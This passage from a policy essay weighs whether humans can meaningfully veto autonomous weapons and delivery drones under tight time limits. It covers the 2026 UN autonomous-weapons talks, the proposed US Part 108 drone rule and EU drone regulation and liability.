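The best case for letting machines act alone comes from defence. If a radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away and the missile flies at 600 metres per second, it will arrive in 15 seconds. NASA's drone pilots took 8.6 seconds on average to respond to an urgent warning, which would leave about six seconds for the interceptor. With ten missiles in the air, a person could not consider each of them. A rule meant to keep people in charge by requiring their approval for every shot could therefore lead to their deaths.

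Supporters also argue that machines could cause less harm. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and a drone can wait for better information where a soldier might shoot in self-defence. Russia claimed such advantages for autonomous weapons at a meeting before the UN weapons conference, according to a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia gave no evidence there of how large these advantages are.

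The case for human control is strongest when the target is a person. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that autonomous weapons could be used against people in any realistic combat situation without a significant risk of breaking the laws of war. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected, and a machine may not recognise them. The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of commuters by the time of the strike.

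The two arguments mostly concern different situations. An incoming missile requires a quick decision and is unlikely to be mistaken for a bus. There is no such urgency with a parked lorry, so if an operator has only ten seconds to veto a strike on it, somebody chose that limit. The harder cases fall in between, like the Tornado, where the machine misclassified the situation. The Patriot crew's approval did not correct that mistake, so requiring a human decision on each target is not enough if the person sees only the machine's conclusion.

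Operators can also run short of time because a force wants to strike many targets. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. If ten teams divided the targets, they would have over 14 minutes for each, so the time pressure depends partly on how many people a commander assigns to checking.

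### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible future instrument.

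The group defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes the definition very broad. The definition might even cover a sensor that could feed into such an attack.

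A drone that strikes unless its operator vetoes the attack within ten seconds would seem to fit the description that the experts adopted in September, because it can kill without the operator doing anything. A drone that waits for a click would seem not to fit, even if the operator clicks without looking. An earlier draft addressed this by also covering weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed that wording as a guard against loopholes. The September description has no such clause.

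The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits that people set in advance on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. An operator with ten seconds to act would depend heavily on these limits.

The drafters went back and forth on whether users must be able to predict what a weapon will do. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* objected that a requirement for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects had disappeared from the text. By July a similar requirement was back, and the ICRC called it essential. According to NV's account of the *Washington Post* report, US and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed in September, along with a requirement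 that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The verification requirement would have come closest to guaranteeing a human decision on each target.

Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the result as the basis for a treaty.

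The full conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome, while the Swiss hosts called it a "significant step forward".

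For now, a state that gives its operators ten seconds to decide is accountable for that only under its own policy and the existing laws of war. Those laws require attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time the system's designers give operators.

### Who answers under the proposed US drone rule

Civil rules are more specific about who is responsible. Under Part 107, the US rule for small drones, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Without a waiver, one person may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight. These limits assume that the pilot can see what is happening and respond. Delivery companies have needed waivers, exemptions and other approvals to operate outside them.

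The proposed Part 108 rule for flights beyond the operator's sight would move much of the responsibility to the company. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. It missed the 7 December deadline, Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposal therefore still has no legal force, and its details may change.

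The proposal would replace the traditional remote pilot with two roles. A company would appoint an operations supervisor to be in charge of safety across all its flights, and flight coordinators to watch flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but the company would have to train them and make sure they were qualified. The drones would have to be simple to direct, so a coordinator would send one home or make it land rather than steer it.

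If a drone came down on the sports field, the FAA would therefore look first to the company, which chose the software and the ten-second limit. This fits the principle that responsibility should match the ability to control, and it should make moral crumple zones less likely, though a company could still dismiss a coordinator for failing to press "cancel". US courts decide compensation separately, mostly under state law. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and an injured person may also be able to sue the manufacturer over a defect.

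In exchange for less blame, the coordinator could lose some power to refuse unsafe flights. A remote pilot who thinks a flight is unsafe can refuse it and point to the law, which gives the pilot the final say, whereas a coordinator's power to refuse would depend more on company procedures. It is fair to relieve people of blame for decisions they can't make, but doing so can also make it easier to stop consulting them.

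Part of the safety system around these roles is also unfinished. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Even a generous time limit doesn't help a coordinator who never receives the information about an approaching aircraft.

### The European approach

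The European Union has kept the role of remote pilot. Its main drone regulation, 2019/947, sorts flights by risk into an "open" category for simple flights, a "specific" category that generally needs a risk assessment and permission, and a "certified" category for the most dangerous flights. Most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight are in the specific category. The delivery company must designate a remote pilot for each flight, and the pilot must stop the flight if continuing could endanger people, property or other aircraft.

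The regulation allows an exception for autonomous operations, in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The company must then allocate the pilot's duties in some other way for every phase of the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes autonomous flights from automatic ones, in which a drone follows a preset route and a pilot must be ready to deal with anything unexpected. The agency does not allow autonomous flights in the open category.

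The ten-second veto falls between the two. Because the pilot has a cancel button, the pilot can formally intervene, so the flight is not autonomous and the duty to stop a dangerous flight applies in full. But a pilot who needs twelve seconds to judge a detour cannot meaningfully intervene. If regulators considered only the button, European law could hold that pilot to a duty that the software's time limit makes impossible to fulfil. If they also considered the time available, the company would have to show that its pilots can use the veto, or admit that the flight is autonomous and assign the duty to someone who can carry it out before take-off.

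An injured spectator's claim would mostly depend on national law. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, is liable for harm to people on the ground even without proof of fault. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a timer too short for people to use made the drone's software defective, the spectator could claim against the manufacturer.
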